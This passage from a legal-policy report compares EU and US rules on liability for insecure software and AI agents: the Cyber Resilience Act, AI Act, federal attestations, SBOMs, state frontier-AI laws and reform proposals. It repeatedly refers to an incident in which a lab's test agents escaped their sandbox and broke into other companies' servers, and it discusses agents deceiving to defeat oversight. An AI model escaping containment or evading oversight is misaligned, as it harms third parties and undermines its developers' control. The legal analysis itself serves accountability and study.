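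Companies that give software away and sell support for it are harder to classify. The text of the Cyber Resilience Act suggests that charging more than cost for support can be a commercial activity. Orrick reports that, under the final guidance, offering support as a separate purchase does not by itself place the software on the market. Such a company might therefore have no manufacturer's duties under the Act but still be strictly liable for a defect under the Product Liability Directive, because the guidance interprets only the Act.

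TechRadar's *Open source foundations unite on common standards for EU’s Cyber Resilience Act* reports that critics feared the original proposal would deter people from publishing open-source code. The exemptions largely meet that objection. Volunteers can accept donations, as long as these are not in effect payment for the software. Vendors that profit from open-source code must check it and send their fixes to the people who wrote it.

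Volunteers may still get more unpaid work, because every vendor doing due diligence has questions for the maintainer. Recital 21 partly addresses this with voluntary security attestations, which the companies using a component could pay for. The final guidance also leaves some organisations unsure whether they count as stewards. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy wanted the Commission to say that a company giving a project only incidental help is not a steward, but the Commission did not do so.

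The objection is stronger for small companies that sell software. A three-person company that licenses a conversion library to agent vendors has most of the same duties as JFrog, including risk assessments, an SBOM and years of updates. The concessions are modest. Authorities cannot fine micro and small enterprises for missing the 24-hour deadline, and some of their paperwork is simpler. cyberresilienceact.eu reports that ENISA's work with smaller firms in summer 2026 found them more aware of the Act than able to comply with it. The site offers compliance tools, so it has some interest in this problem. A few useful libraries may disappear or end up with larger owners. But a flaw in a small company's library can do as much damage as a flaw in a large company's, and a customer cannot tell which is inside the agent.

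### The AI Act's supply chain

Under the AI Act, a company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market is a "provider". The Act's strictest rules apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or help run critical infrastructure. An agent that sorts receipts is not high-risk. It can be hard to tell whether a general-purpose agent is, and the Commission published draft guidance on this question on 19 May 2026, according to Alston & Bird (2026).

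A customer can also become a provider without writing any code. Under Article 25, a business that repurposes an ordinary office agent to rank job applicants can become the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties that follow. The original vendor then has to cooperate, unless it had clearly ruled out such a use. Reed and colleagues note that the companies that adapt a model are often smaller and less technically capable than its developer, so a recruitment agency could struggle to meet these duties.

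Article 25(4) of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with each company that supplies a component, tool or service for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. A company that supplies a commercial sandbox for a recruitment agent would presumably need one. Publishers of free and open-source components do not, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model, so the kernel developers are again exempt.

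These agreements do not have to specify who pays for harm, but they could affect a later dispute about it. A supplier that was told in writing what its sandbox will protect can hardly claim that it did not know. A provider that never asked about known weaknesses will also look careless. The Commission plans guidelines on how responsibilities along the supply chain work in practice, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.

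High-risk systems must also resist attacks that exploit their vulnerabilities, and providers must report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. Most of these rules do not apply yet. A separate part of the digital omnibus postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that EU safety law already regulates, such as machinery. According to the Council of the EU's text of these amendments, Parliament's position dates from 16 June 2026.

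### The most capable models

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the omnibus did not postpone them. The strictest cover models with "systemic risk", a category presumed to include any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Under Article 55, providers of these models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against attack, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay.

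The cybersecurity duty in Article 55 requires a lab to protect the model and the computers it runs on, mainly against theft and tampering. The risk that the model will attack others falls under the separate duty to reduce systemic risks.

The definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Hugging Face's lawyers could argue that the July attack fits either category, though neither naturally describes a break-in at a software company. A voluntary 2025 code of practice, which OpenAI signed, is clearer. It specifically mentions cyberattacks and gives a lab five days to make its first report on a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model.

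The Commission's power to fine these providers up to 3% of turnover or €15 million began only on 2 August 2026, two weeks after OpenAI's agents were stopped. The Commission can also evaluate models, and its rules on evaluations refer to its powers to appoint independent experts and to request access to a model, including its source code. For a court trying to understand why an agent left its sandbox, such an expert evaluation could be more useful than anything the lab has published.

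### Testing before release

Neither law covers most testing inside a company. The Cyber Resilience Act applies to products on the market and to test versions that a company gives to outsiders, which recital 37 allows for a limited time and after a risk assessment. OpenAI never intentionally released its agents outside the company, and under the Commission's draft, internal build systems and security testing are not part of the product. The Act would therefore not have covered the sandbox in which OpenAI tested its models, even if all the Act's duties had already applied.

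JFrog sells its package server, Artifactory, to customers who install it themselves, so the Cyber Resilience Act covers it if JFrog supplies it in the EU. If OpenAI's agents broke into the server in the same way today, JFrog would have to decide within hours whether they were malicious actors. JFrog could then have a legal duty to warn the authorities about its server, while OpenAI would have none under this Act.

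Article 2(8) of the AI Act likewise excludes research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A claimant would probably fail in arguing that the test became a real-world one as soon as the agents reached the internet, because the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. The European Office of Cyprus reports that companies and others have asked for clearer guidance on how the research exemptions apply to product development.

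OpenAI might have had some duties for GPT-5.6 Sol if that model was already on the EU market. Article 55 of the AI Act refers to risks from a model's development as well as its use. The Act's research exclusion very likely covers the unreleased model that caused most of the damage.

EU law currently regulates an office agent on a translator's laptop more closely than hundreds of agents practising attacks on a lab's servers. Lawmakers had a good reason to exempt research, since labs would learn about dangers more slowly if they needed permission for every experiment. But a rule could require containment without restricting what labs may test.

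### From a breach to a claim

Neither the Cyber Resilience Act nor the AI Act gives victims a right to compensation. EU data protection law expressly grants one, so its absence here looks deliberate. The two acts aim to prevent harm across a whole market, and their fines do not go to victims. Victims have to sue under another law, where they can use a breach of either act as evidence.

For private individuals, that law is usually the Product Liability Directive. Recital 31 of the Cyber Resilience Act links the two and mentions missing security updates as a possible ground for liability. Suppose the translator in Munich loses her videos to an agent launched in 2028. An insecure default or a late patch could trigger the Directive's presumption of a defect, because the rules on both exist to prevent this kind of damage. An incomplete SBOM would probably not be enough, since a complete one would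 not have saved her files. A late report to the authorities might help her claim if an earlier warning would have reached her in time to switch the agent off.

The Directive takes effect a year before most duties under the Cyber Resilience Act do, so someone who buys an agent in between will usually have to argue that it was defective without being able to point to a breach of those duties.

The vendor's paperwork may help the translator as much as the presumption does. A vendor must write down its risk assessment and keep the technical documentation for at least ten years. If the assessment mentions that a kernel bug could expose the whole disk, it shows that the vendor knew about the danger; otherwise the vendor has to explain why it overlooked something so basic. The translator could request these documents under the Directive's disclosure rules.

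Businesses cannot claim under the Directive, but a regulatory breach may support a claim under national law. Section 823(2) of Germany's Civil Code makes a company liable if it culpably breaks a law meant to protect the claimant, and that liability can cover purely financial loss. The translator might therefore recover the value of the work she had done for clients, a loss the Directive excludes.

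German courts have not settled whether the Cyber Resilience Act is such a law. The best precedent comes from the diesel scandal. In *QB v Mercedes-Benz Group* (2023), the Court of Justice held that EU rules on vehicle approval protected individual buyers as well as the public. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then allowed buyers of cars with illegal emissions software to claim between 5% and 15% of the price, even if the manufacturer had only been negligent. A claimant could point to recital 32, which refers to protecting "consumers and organisations" from cybersecurity risks. The vendor would reply that the Act regulates a market and leaves compensation to the Directive. The claimant's argument seems slightly stronger than the vendor's for rules on defaults and updates, but much weaker for rules on paperwork.

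Individual losses will often be too small to justify a lawsuit. The Cyber Resilience Act therefore amends the EU's rules on representative actions so that consumer organisations can sue over breaches that harm consumers collectively. They can ask a court to stop the breach and seek compensation where the underlying law provides it.

A vendor that complies with both laws can still be liable. Under the Directive, compliance is a defence only if the legal requirements themselves caused the defect, and neither act requires an agent to have access to the whole disk. In a negligence case, compliance would be good evidence of care, but a court could decide that a vendor who had read about a specific danger should have done more.

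## US rules on secure software and its components

The United States has no general counterpart to the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. Since 2021 the federal government has mainly tried to improve software through its own purchasing, hoping that suppliers would extend the higher standards to their other customers. The government withdrew much of that system in January 2026. An agent vendor can still be liable for what it tells a federal buyer about its components, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and several states have powers over companies that never sell to the government.

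### Conditions on federal purchases

In 2020 Russian hackers got into federal agencies through a software update from SolarWinds. President Biden responded in May 2021 with Executive Order 14028. Section 4 of the order, in the Federal Register (2021), required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write guidance on secure software development. The guidance had to cover SBOMs, attestations (signed statements that a producer follows secure practices) and, "to the extent practicable", the integrity of open-source code inside a product. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) then barred agencies from using most new software until its producer had signed an attestation. OMB let each agency decide whether to also ask for an SBOM.

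The government took these attestations largely on trust. Executive Order 14144, *Strengthening and Promoting Innovation in the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025), would have required suppliers to submit evidence and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to check a sample. The government would have published the results and named the suppliers, and the order encouraged officials to refer failed attestations to the Attorney General.

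But Biden signed the order four days before leaving office, and President Trump struck out these provisions in June 2025 with the order *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025). The older attestation process survived, as the law firm Jenner & Block noted in *White House Narrows and Refocuses Biden Executive Order on Strengthening Federal Cybersecurity*. On 23 January 2026, OMB rescinded the two memoranda behind it in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026), calling the process "unproven and burdensome".

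| Measure | What it did | Position now |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14028 (2021) | Called for guidance on secure development, SBOMs and attestations, and for a standard contract clause | Neither later change revoked it |
| OMB memoranda of 2022 and 2023 | Made an attestation a condition of using most software | OMB rescinded both in January 2026 |
| CISA's attestation form (2024) | Gave suppliers one standard statement to sign | Each agency may choose to use it |
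| Executive Order 14144, sections 2(a) and 2(b) (2025) | Added evidence, checks and referrals | Trump struck them out in June 2025 |
| OMB memorandum of January 2026 | Lets each agency set its own security terms | In force |

An agency must still keep a complete inventory of its software and have a policy for judging whether it is secure. It may ask for the old form or for a contract term that entitles it to an SBOM on request. For a cloud platform, OMB says this term should cover the software running in production, which would matter for an agent that works mostly on its vendor's servers.

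A supplier therefore owes a federal agency whatever their contract requires, and owes nothing under these measures if it has no federal customers. The form was meant to standardise the checks on suppliers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified*, so a company with ten federal customers may now face ten sets of terms. The standard contract clause might have prevented this, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *Rapid Reaction* to the June 2025 order described implementation of Executive Order 14028 as still incomplete. Medical devices are an important exception, because since 2023 a federal statute has required makers of most internet-capable devices to give the Food and Drug Administration an SBOM that includes open-source components.

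### What a supplier signs

The attestation is still worth understanding, because agencies may keep using it and many suppliers have already signed one. Under CISA's *Secure Software Development Attestation Form Instructions* (2024), the chief executive or an authorised employee states that, to the best of their knowledge, the company consistently does four things:

- It develops and builds the software in secure environments, with separate systems, multi-factor login, encryption of credentials where practicable, and monitoring.
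- It makes a good-faith effort to manage the security of its own code and of third-party components, using automated tools or something comparable.
- It keeps records of where its code and components came from, as far as feasible.
- It checks for vulnerabilities before each release and deals with those that outsiders report.

These promises come from NIST's Secure Software Development Framework, a set of recommended practices in four groups: preparing the organisation, protecting the software, producing well-secured software and responding to vulnerabilities. The form draws on all four groups but leaves out many of their tasks. Its appendix links the promise about vulnerability checks to two NIST tasks on secure default settings, but the text the executive signs does not mention settings.

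The form covers code the producer wrote and expressly excludes third-party components built into the product. A vendor would not be making a false statement merely because its agent contained an undiscovered kernel bug, but it would be if it claimed to manage vulnerabilities in its components with tools it did not have.

These rules are harder to apply to a configuration choice like Cowork's shared disk. Suppose a vendor had signed the form, sold a similar agent to a federal agency, and closed a researcher's report about the disk as "informative". The vendor could say that it had reviewed the report, as promised, and had not considered the problem a vulnerability. A court would probably accept that unless internal messages showed that the vendor's engineers thought otherwise.

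An attestation also covers later versions of the product until the supplier tells the agency that its practices have changed. A company that signed one in 2024 and has since cut its security team may still be bound by it, despite OMB's memorandum.

### When the statement is false

The False Claims Act makes a company liable if it knowingly submits a false claim for federal money or makes a false statement that matters to such a claim. A supplier that signs an untrue attestation and then invoices the agency may have done both. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, so an executive who signs without asking whether the company scans its components is at risk, but one who makes an honest mistake is not. This standard is easier to meet than the knowledge LASST must prove against OpenAI under California's computer crime law.

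The government can recover three times its loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. A private person who knows of the fraud can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money. Outsiders can seldom tell how a company develops its software, so these whistleblowers matter more now that CISA will not be checking samples.

In July 2025 Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle a case of this kind. The Justice Department alleged that between 2016 and 2023 the company sold federal agencies machines with vulnerable software, lacked an adequate programme for finding and fixing the flaws, and falsely claimed to meet cybersecurity standards, including NIST's. The settlement included no finding of liability. A former Illumina director who brought the case received $1.9 million. The department did not need to show that anyone had broken into a machine,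 because in its view the agencies had paid for security they did not get.

The case did not depend on CISA's form, so similar claims are still possible after the withdrawal of the attestation requirement. A misleading answer in a bid or a product brochure can be enough. But the withdrawal gives suppliers a new argument. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that a false statement creates liability only if it was material to the government's decision to pay. A supplier could quote OMB's criticism of the attestations as evidence that they were not material. The government would answer that until January 2026 agencies generally could not use the software without an attestation, which is good evidence that it mattered at the time. The government's position may be stronger for newer contracts, since an agency that chooses to demand an attestation presumably cares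 about it.

Upstream suppliers can also be liable, because the Act covers anyone who causes another company to submit a false claim. If a sandbox company lied to an agent vendor about its testing, and the vendor repeated the lie to a federal agency in good faith, the government could sue the sandbox company. A volunteer project that makes no promises faces little risk of liability under the Act. Any money recovered goes to the government and the whistleblower, so an agency employee who lost personal files to an escaped agent would have to sue separately.

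### The Log4j warning

Section 5 of the FTC Act lets the FTC act against unfair or deceptive business practices, whether or not the company has a government contract. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a federal appeals court confirmed that poor data security can meet this test. The case involved a hotel company that hackers had broken into three times.

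A critical bug in Log4j, a free upstream component that Java programs use to record their activity, became public in December 2021. Log4j was inside so many products that companies spent weeks working out which of theirs contained it. On 4 January 2022 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) warned that it would use its "full legal authority" against companies that failed to take reasonable steps to protect consumers' data from Log4j "or similar known vulnerabilities in the future". It cited its settlement with Equifax over another unpatched component.

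The FTC's Log4j warning was a blog post, not a binding rule. The FTC acknowledged that volunteers maintain many open-source projects and often lack the resources to respond to incidents, but it addressed its demands to the businesses that use the code. It also generally has no legal power over true nonprofits such as the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Log4j. Once a flaw is public and a fix exists, the FTC expects the company that built the component into its product to find it and install the fix.

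A vendor in Anthropic's position in July 2026 would be close to that situation, because the kernel bug already had a public fix but office workers could hardly install it themselves. The vendor would argue that nobody is known to have lost anything and that substantial injury was unlikely. The commission might find deception easier to prove if the vendor had told customers that its agent could see only the folder they had picked. The origin of the bug would hardly matter, as in California's suit against OpenAI.

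The FTC cited Equifax in its threat, but its power to obtain money for consumers had shrunk since Equifax settled in 2019. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the commission could not use its usual court procedure to obtain that money. Its other procedures are slower and narrower, and it usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair practice. It can issue an order, often lasting 20 years, that requires the company to improve its security, and it can seek fines if the company disobeys. The order must be specific. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), an appeals court threw out an order that in effect required a company to make its security reasonable.

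Victims cannot sue under the FTC Act. Many states have similar laws that allow private claims, including the Unfair Competition Law that LASST is using against OpenAI.

### What an SBOM would have done in 2026

A company with an SBOM, a searchable list of the components in its software, could have found the programs affected by the Log4j flaw in minutes. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which 17 other agencies from around the world co-authored, sets out what an SBOM should contain but creates no new legal duty. An SBOM should give the name, version and producer of each component, and a digital fingerprint that identifies the exact copy of the code. The 2021 version required only the top layer of components, as the EU still does, but the new one also covers components inside other components.

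For Cowork, an SBOM would have shown the version of the Linux kernel inside the virtual machine. From 16 June, a company's security software could have matched that version against the public catalogue and flagged every Mac running Cowork in local mode. This would have helped because that software cannot inspect the inside of the virtual machine, and an administrator might assume that updating the Macs had solved the problem. The match would not always be reliable, since Linux distributors often add a fix to an older version without changing its main number. The vendor can resolve that uncertainty with a separate notice stating whether the bug affects its product.

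The administrator might still have drawn the wrong conclusion. The list would have shown a kernel bug inside a virtual machine, which usually contains the damage, but not that this machine had write access to the whole disk. CISA lets producers include configuration files in an SBOM but does not require them to, so an SBOM that complied fully with the guidance could have left out the disk access, which was the most important fact.

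An SBOM would have helped OpenAI even less. The company ran its own Artifactory server and knew it. The agents got out on 8 July through a flaw that nobody had reported, so no vulnerability database listed it. An SBOM might have revealed an outdated copy of the server, if OpenAI had one, but JFrog published the July vulnerabilities only after the break-in at Hugging Face. An SBOM also would not have listed the shared credential or the decision to resume testing.

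In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published voluntary minimum elements for an "SBOM for AI", which add information about models, training data and infrastructure. An SBOM that followed them would list the package managers and runtime environments an agent depends on, the data flow between its parts, and security measures such as access controls. A conscientious vendor might therefore disclose a shared disk, although the guidance does not specifically list shared disks.

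The group also considered listing an AI system's level of autonomy. It accepted that this would help people judge how much damage a compromised system could do, especially an agent, but decided not to make it a separate element, partly because countries may deal with autonomy through safety rules. That is understandable, since seven governments and the EU had to agree on the document. But autonomy may matter most to a buyer comparing two agents with the same components. Their lists could be nearly identical even if one agent asks before each command and the other works unsupervised all night.

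These lists can also be wrong. CISA tells producers to state whether missing information is unknown or deliberately withheld, but its minimum elements do not cover the list's accuracy and completeness. TechInformed's *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components* highlights this gap. Schleifer (2026), introducing an interview with the SBOM pioneer Allan Friedman in *Software Transparency Is Changing*, writes that knowing what is inside software is only a first step.

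An SBOM may matter more in court than in preventing an escape. A vendor that listed the vulnerable kernel in its own product can hardly claim it did not know the kernel was there, and a dated list helps establish when it should have acted. But a business customer that received the list and ignored a well-publicised flaw in a listed component might see its own compensation reduced. A small customer, such as a photo studio without an IT department, should not face the same argument, because receiving a file of several thousand component names does not give it any real control over them.

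### State laws on frontier AI

Three states have passed laws aimed at the companies that develop the most capable models. California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. California's main duties apply only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. New York uses the same revenue threshold. These laws are meant for companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, not for JFrog, the Linux developers or most vendors that build agents on somebody else's model.

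| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers must publish one and follow it | Large developers must publish one | Broadly similar to the other two |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Broadly similar to the other two |
| Independent audits | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |

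The Paypers, a trade publication, describes the Illinois law as similar to the others. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers.

SB 53 covers the use of unreleased models inside a company, which EU law mostly does not. A large developer's framework must explain how the developer manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model will get around the company's oversight. The developer must also send the state regular summaries of its assessments of those risks. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about how it is following its framework, so the Attorney General may have another claim if a developer promises monitoring that it does not carry out.

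The duty to report a "critical safety incident" is much narrower than the term suggests. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Another category covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which under SB 53 involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Based on the published figures, the attack on Hugging Face was far below both thresholds.

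OpenAI might have had to report the incident if its agents had used deception to defeat its controls in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. This reporting requirement excludes tests designed to provoke such deception. ExploitGym tested hacking, so the exclusion might not have applied, but California would still have had to show the greater risk. A lab whose agents break into another company's servers may therefore have no duty to tell the state. New York's shorter deadline applies only if the incident meets the definition.

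None of the three laws appears to mention upstream components, SBOMs or sandbox settings. SB 53 requires a lab's framework to cover cybersecurity, but the aim is to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and tampering. A lab could meet that requirement and still give its agents a shared credential for a package server. The Illinois audits could be more useful, because an auditor may ask whether the containment a lab describes exists in practice. How much the audits find will depend on how specific the lab's framework is.

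The laws do not give victims a right to compensation. Only California's Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53, of up to $1 million per violation. New York also leaves enforcement to the state, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, and Illinois appears to have followed them. California's law gives some rights to whistleblowers, but not to a company in Hugging Face's position. Such a company could not obtain a lab's incident report through a public records request, because SB 53 exempts those reports from disclosure.

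A victim may still be able to use SB 53 indirectly. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the California Supreme Court let customers base an Unfair Competition Law claim on a federal banking statute that gave them no right to sue. A claimant who had lost money could try the same with SB 53, but the lab would argue that the legislature meant to leave enforcement to the Attorney General. A successful claim would lead only to an injunction or the return of money, not damages. The lab's published framework is probably more valuable as evidence in an ordinary negligence case. If a lab wrote that it would monitor its agents continuously and then left them unmonitored over a weekend, the victim would not need an expert to explain which precaution was missing.

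## Proposals to make software and AI makers liable

US law leaves many victims of insecure software to bear their own financial losses. *Realigning Incentives to Build Better Software* (2025) argues that good coding standards already exist, but that nobody enforces them and companies often skip them to save time and money. Most reform proposals share the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's 1970 idea that the law should place a loss on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply.

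### The cheapest preventer

A company that has to pay for a loss will try to prevent it if prevention costs less. Judge Learned Hand applied similar reasoning to negligence in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Under his formula, a company is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the size of the loss multiplied by its probability.

Suppose an agent's sandbox depends on a commercial library, and the vendor's settings leave each customer's whole disk exposed if the library fails. All the figures are invented:

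- Without precautions, there is a 2% chance each year of an escape that costs the vendor's customers €20 million, so the expected loss is €400,000 a year.
- The vendor can limit the agent to one folder for €50,000 a year, which cuts the risk by 90%.
- The supplier can search the library thoroughly for bugs for €2 million a year, which cuts the risk by 80%.

The table adds the yearly cost of prevention to the expected loss that remains.

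| Who acts | One product | 2,000 similar products |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | €400,000 | €800 million |
| Vendors only | €90,000 | €180 million |
| Supplier only | €2.08 million | €162 million |
| Both | €2.06 million | €118 million |

If only one product uses the library, the vendor should change the setting and the supplier should do nothing, because the supplier's search would cost five times the expected loss. But one search protects every product that uses the library. If the vendors don't change their settings, the search pays for itself once seven products use the library. With more than 40 products, the search costs less than changing the setting in all of them.

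With 2,000 products, the cheapest solution is for both the supplier and the vendors to act. If the supplier had to pay for all the harm, vendors would have no reason to change their settings, even though changing them would still save €44 million a year overall. The test therefore does not always identify a single party.

It also requires figures that a court will rarely have. The supplier may not know what its customers use the library to protect, and AI agents are quickly making bug searches cheaper. If volunteers maintain the library, they won't have €2 million for the search. The vendors could fund it for €1,000 each, but each would prefer to let the others pay.

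### Who would pay under the main proposals

In March 2023, the Biden administration's National Cybersecurity Strategy called for a law making companies liable for insecure software. According to Pillsbury's *Biden Administration Proposes Cyber Strategy Shift*, responsibility would fall on those "most capable of taking action to prevent bad outcomes", and expressly not on open-source developers whose components end up in commercial products. The law would have stopped companies from shifting liability to users by contract, but a safe harbour would have protected those that followed secure practices. In the Cowork case, this approach would have favoured holding Anthropic liable rather than the kernel developers. It is less clear how it would have applied to OpenAI and JFrog, since both are companies and each could have prevented part of the problem. Congress has not passed such a law.

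In 2020, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had created to review US cyber strategy, proposed making the "final goods assembler" liable for known vulnerabilities it had not patched. The assembler is the company that puts the finished product together. The Atlantic Council (2022), a think tank, notes that many product liability rules already focus on the party most responsible for selling the product to the user.

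Musser (2025), in *Software Torts and Software Contracts*, explains that an assembler would have met its duty by releasing a patch within 90 days of learning about a vulnerability. Under that rule, Anthropic would have had until at least 14 September 2026 to patch the kernel bug published on 16 June. A Cowork user who lost files to that bug in July would have received no compensation, even if Anthropic could easily have shared less of the disk.

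Musser also criticises reformers for concentrating on vulnerabilities (bugs that an attacker could exploit). A rule limited to vulnerabilities would create no liability for CrowdStrike's faulty update, because there was no attacker. Such a rule could also exclude victims of an agent that escapes by itself, as could the Cyber Resilience Act's reporting rules. Many bugs also become vulnerabilities only in certain configurations. The bug in the photo studio's conversion library could do little damage until the vendor stored a password there.

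*Standards for Software Liability* (Dempsey, 2024) proposes a minimum standard combined with a safe harbour. As *On Software Liabilities* (Schneier, 2024) describes it, the plan divides software flaws into three groups: easy ones that the vendor should have fixed, hard ones that it could not reasonably have found, and those in between. The vendor would be automatically liable for the easy flaws, which Dempsey would define partly from MITRE's list of common software weaknesses. Secure development practices would protect it against liability for the hard flaws, and courts would decide liability for those in between.

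The photo studio's supplier might fall below Dempsey's minimum, because running commands from untrusted input is a well-known type of flaw. The vendor might too, since MITRE's catalogue also includes poorly protected passwords. Cowork's shared disk is harder to classify, and a court would probably have to judge it as a design decision. According to Assured (2024), Dempsey expects courts to divide responsibility case by case where a user's own choices contributed to the harm.

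Chinmayi Sharma and Benjamin Zipursky would instead treat software as a product. According to the Strauss Center's *Sharma Discusses Cybersecurity Liability Issues* (2023), they think product liability would do more than negligence to encourage security and to help courts that know less about software than the industry does. Claimants would rely on the usual test of whether there was a reasonable alternative design. The vendor could obviously have limited the agent to one folder, and the supplier could have provided a version of the library without the bug, so both could be liable. Sharma and Zipursky would also make liability waivers unenforceable and relax the economic loss rule. In *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sharkey likewise considers product liability law one of the most promising ways to reduce harm from AI.

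Musser points out that courts seldom hold manufacturers liable when criminals misuse their products, as when terrorists made a bomb out of fertiliser. This is a problem for a liability proposal concerned with hacking, but it matters much less when an agent escapes by itself, which is closer to an ordinary malfunction.

Bryan Choi, another law professor, doubts that fixed measures of quality can work for something as complex as code. His article *Software as a Profession* (2020) compares developers to doctors, whom courts judge largely by the accepted practice of their profession. If courts judged developers the same way, they would ask whether competent engineers would have shared the whole disk. But accepted practice for agents barely exists yet, and a careless industry could set itself a low standard. Just Security similarly argues that negligence law in general adapts well to each case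 but leaves companies unsure what "reasonable security measures" are.

Choi's earlier *Crashworthy Code* (2019) may be more useful for agents. Carmakers must design cars that protect people in a crash, even if the crash was not the carmaker's fault. By analogy, a vendor would have to limit the damage when software fails, whoever wrote the faulty code. A court would then look mainly at the vendor's settings.

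Musser builds on the comparison with professionals but would have developers owe a duty only to people with whom they have a contract or something close to one. JFrog could then owe OpenAI a duty, but the photo studio owner's sister would probably have no claim against either the vendor or the supplier for a financial loss. This limit would protect companies from claims by millions of strangers but disadvantage people who never had a chance to negotiate.

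Gabriel Weil, a law professor who works on AI risk, wants strict liability for the most dangerous AI. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that courts should treat training and deploying advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, a category that traditionally includes blasting with explosives. He would also allow punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals the risk of a catastrophe too large for anyone to insure or pay for.

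This proposal fits OpenAI's hacking tests much better than product liability law does, because it does not require a sale. OpenAI could not defend itself by showing that it took reasonable care, and Hugging Face's modest loss might lead to a large award. JFrog would stay under the ordinary rules, since running a package server is not unusually dangerous, and the maker of an agent that sorts receipts probably would too. But the traditional doctrine concerns physical harm, so a court would have to extend it to cover a computer break-in.

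### Designing a safe harbour

*Design questions in the software liability debate* (Hamin, Brackett and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 123 articles and other writings on software liability, 34 of which endorsed using secure development standards as part of a liability system. It describes a safe harbour as a ceiling on what the law demands, because a company that reaches it is protected even if its software causes harm. It describes a minimum standard as a floor, below which a company is presumed negligent.

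According to R Street Institute's *Software liability*, Utah, Connecticut and Ohio have already passed similar laws for data breaches, which protect companies whose security programmes reasonably conform to industry standards.

A detailed standard gives companies certainty sooner than years of court decisions would. But Hamin and colleagues note that Microsoft suffered severe security incidents despite promoting secure development. A vendor could likewise scan its code, document every component and patch promptly, and still give its agent access to the whole disk. A safe harbour for agents would therefore need to cover access rights and default settings as well as the development process.

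It would also need to reflect what the agent is doing. Precautions adequate for an office assistant would be far too weak for hundreds of agents practising attacks. Musser makes the same general point about software and doubts that officials can certify a company's security in advance without considering the threats it faces.

Whatever the standard, full immunity leaves the loss with the victim. The sister would get nothing if both companies qualified, even though she could not have prevented the escape. Lawmakers could soften this by treating compliance as evidence of care, or by protecting companies only from punitive damages. Either option would give companies less certainty, and providing certainty is the main reason for a safe harbour.

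### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would create federal product liability for AI. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it on 29 September 2025.

The bill counts any "artificial intelligence system" as a product. Its definition covers software that makes or facilitates predictions, recommendations, actions or decisions using machine learning, statistical models or "other algorithmic or computational methods". Read literally, this could include a conversion library or even an operating system. A court would probably read it more narrowly, because the bill's stated subject is advanced AI. The supplier of an ordinary component would then remain under state law, and only the agent's vendor and the AI lab would face the new federal claims.

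The bill defines a "developer" as anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system. It has no exemption for open source, so a volunteer who publishes an agent could be liable, whereas the 2023 strategy would have protected open-source developers of components.

Claimants could sue a developer for careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express promise, or a defect that made the product unreasonably dangerous. The developer would be strictly liable for such a defect. "Design" includes unexpected skills and behaviours, so a vendor would find it hard to deny responsibility for what its agent did. California's Assembly Bill 316 has a similar effect. A claimant alleging careless design would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative existed.

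The studio's vendor would be a developer, and leaving the password out of the converter would be the reasonable alternative. The studio would be a "deployer" because it uses the agent. A deployer becomes liable as a developer only if it substantially modifies the product or intentionally misuses it and causes harm. A substantial modification must change the product's purpose, function or design in a way that the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated. Choosing a setting the vendor offers would therefore not count. Rewriting the agent to run the studio's payroll might.

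This encourages vendors to offer safe settings, but it may be too generous to a large company that carelessly gives an agent access to everything, because the company would not have modified or intentionally misused the product. The company's victims would have to rely on state negligence law, which the bill leaves in place unless the two conflict.

The bill's rules on shared fault are less carefully drafted. If a developer and a deployer both contributed to a harm, each may be "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". Limiting joint and several liability to each party's own portion seems to defeat its purpose. The bill also has no rule for dividing a loss between two developers, such as a vendor and the lab that supplied its model.

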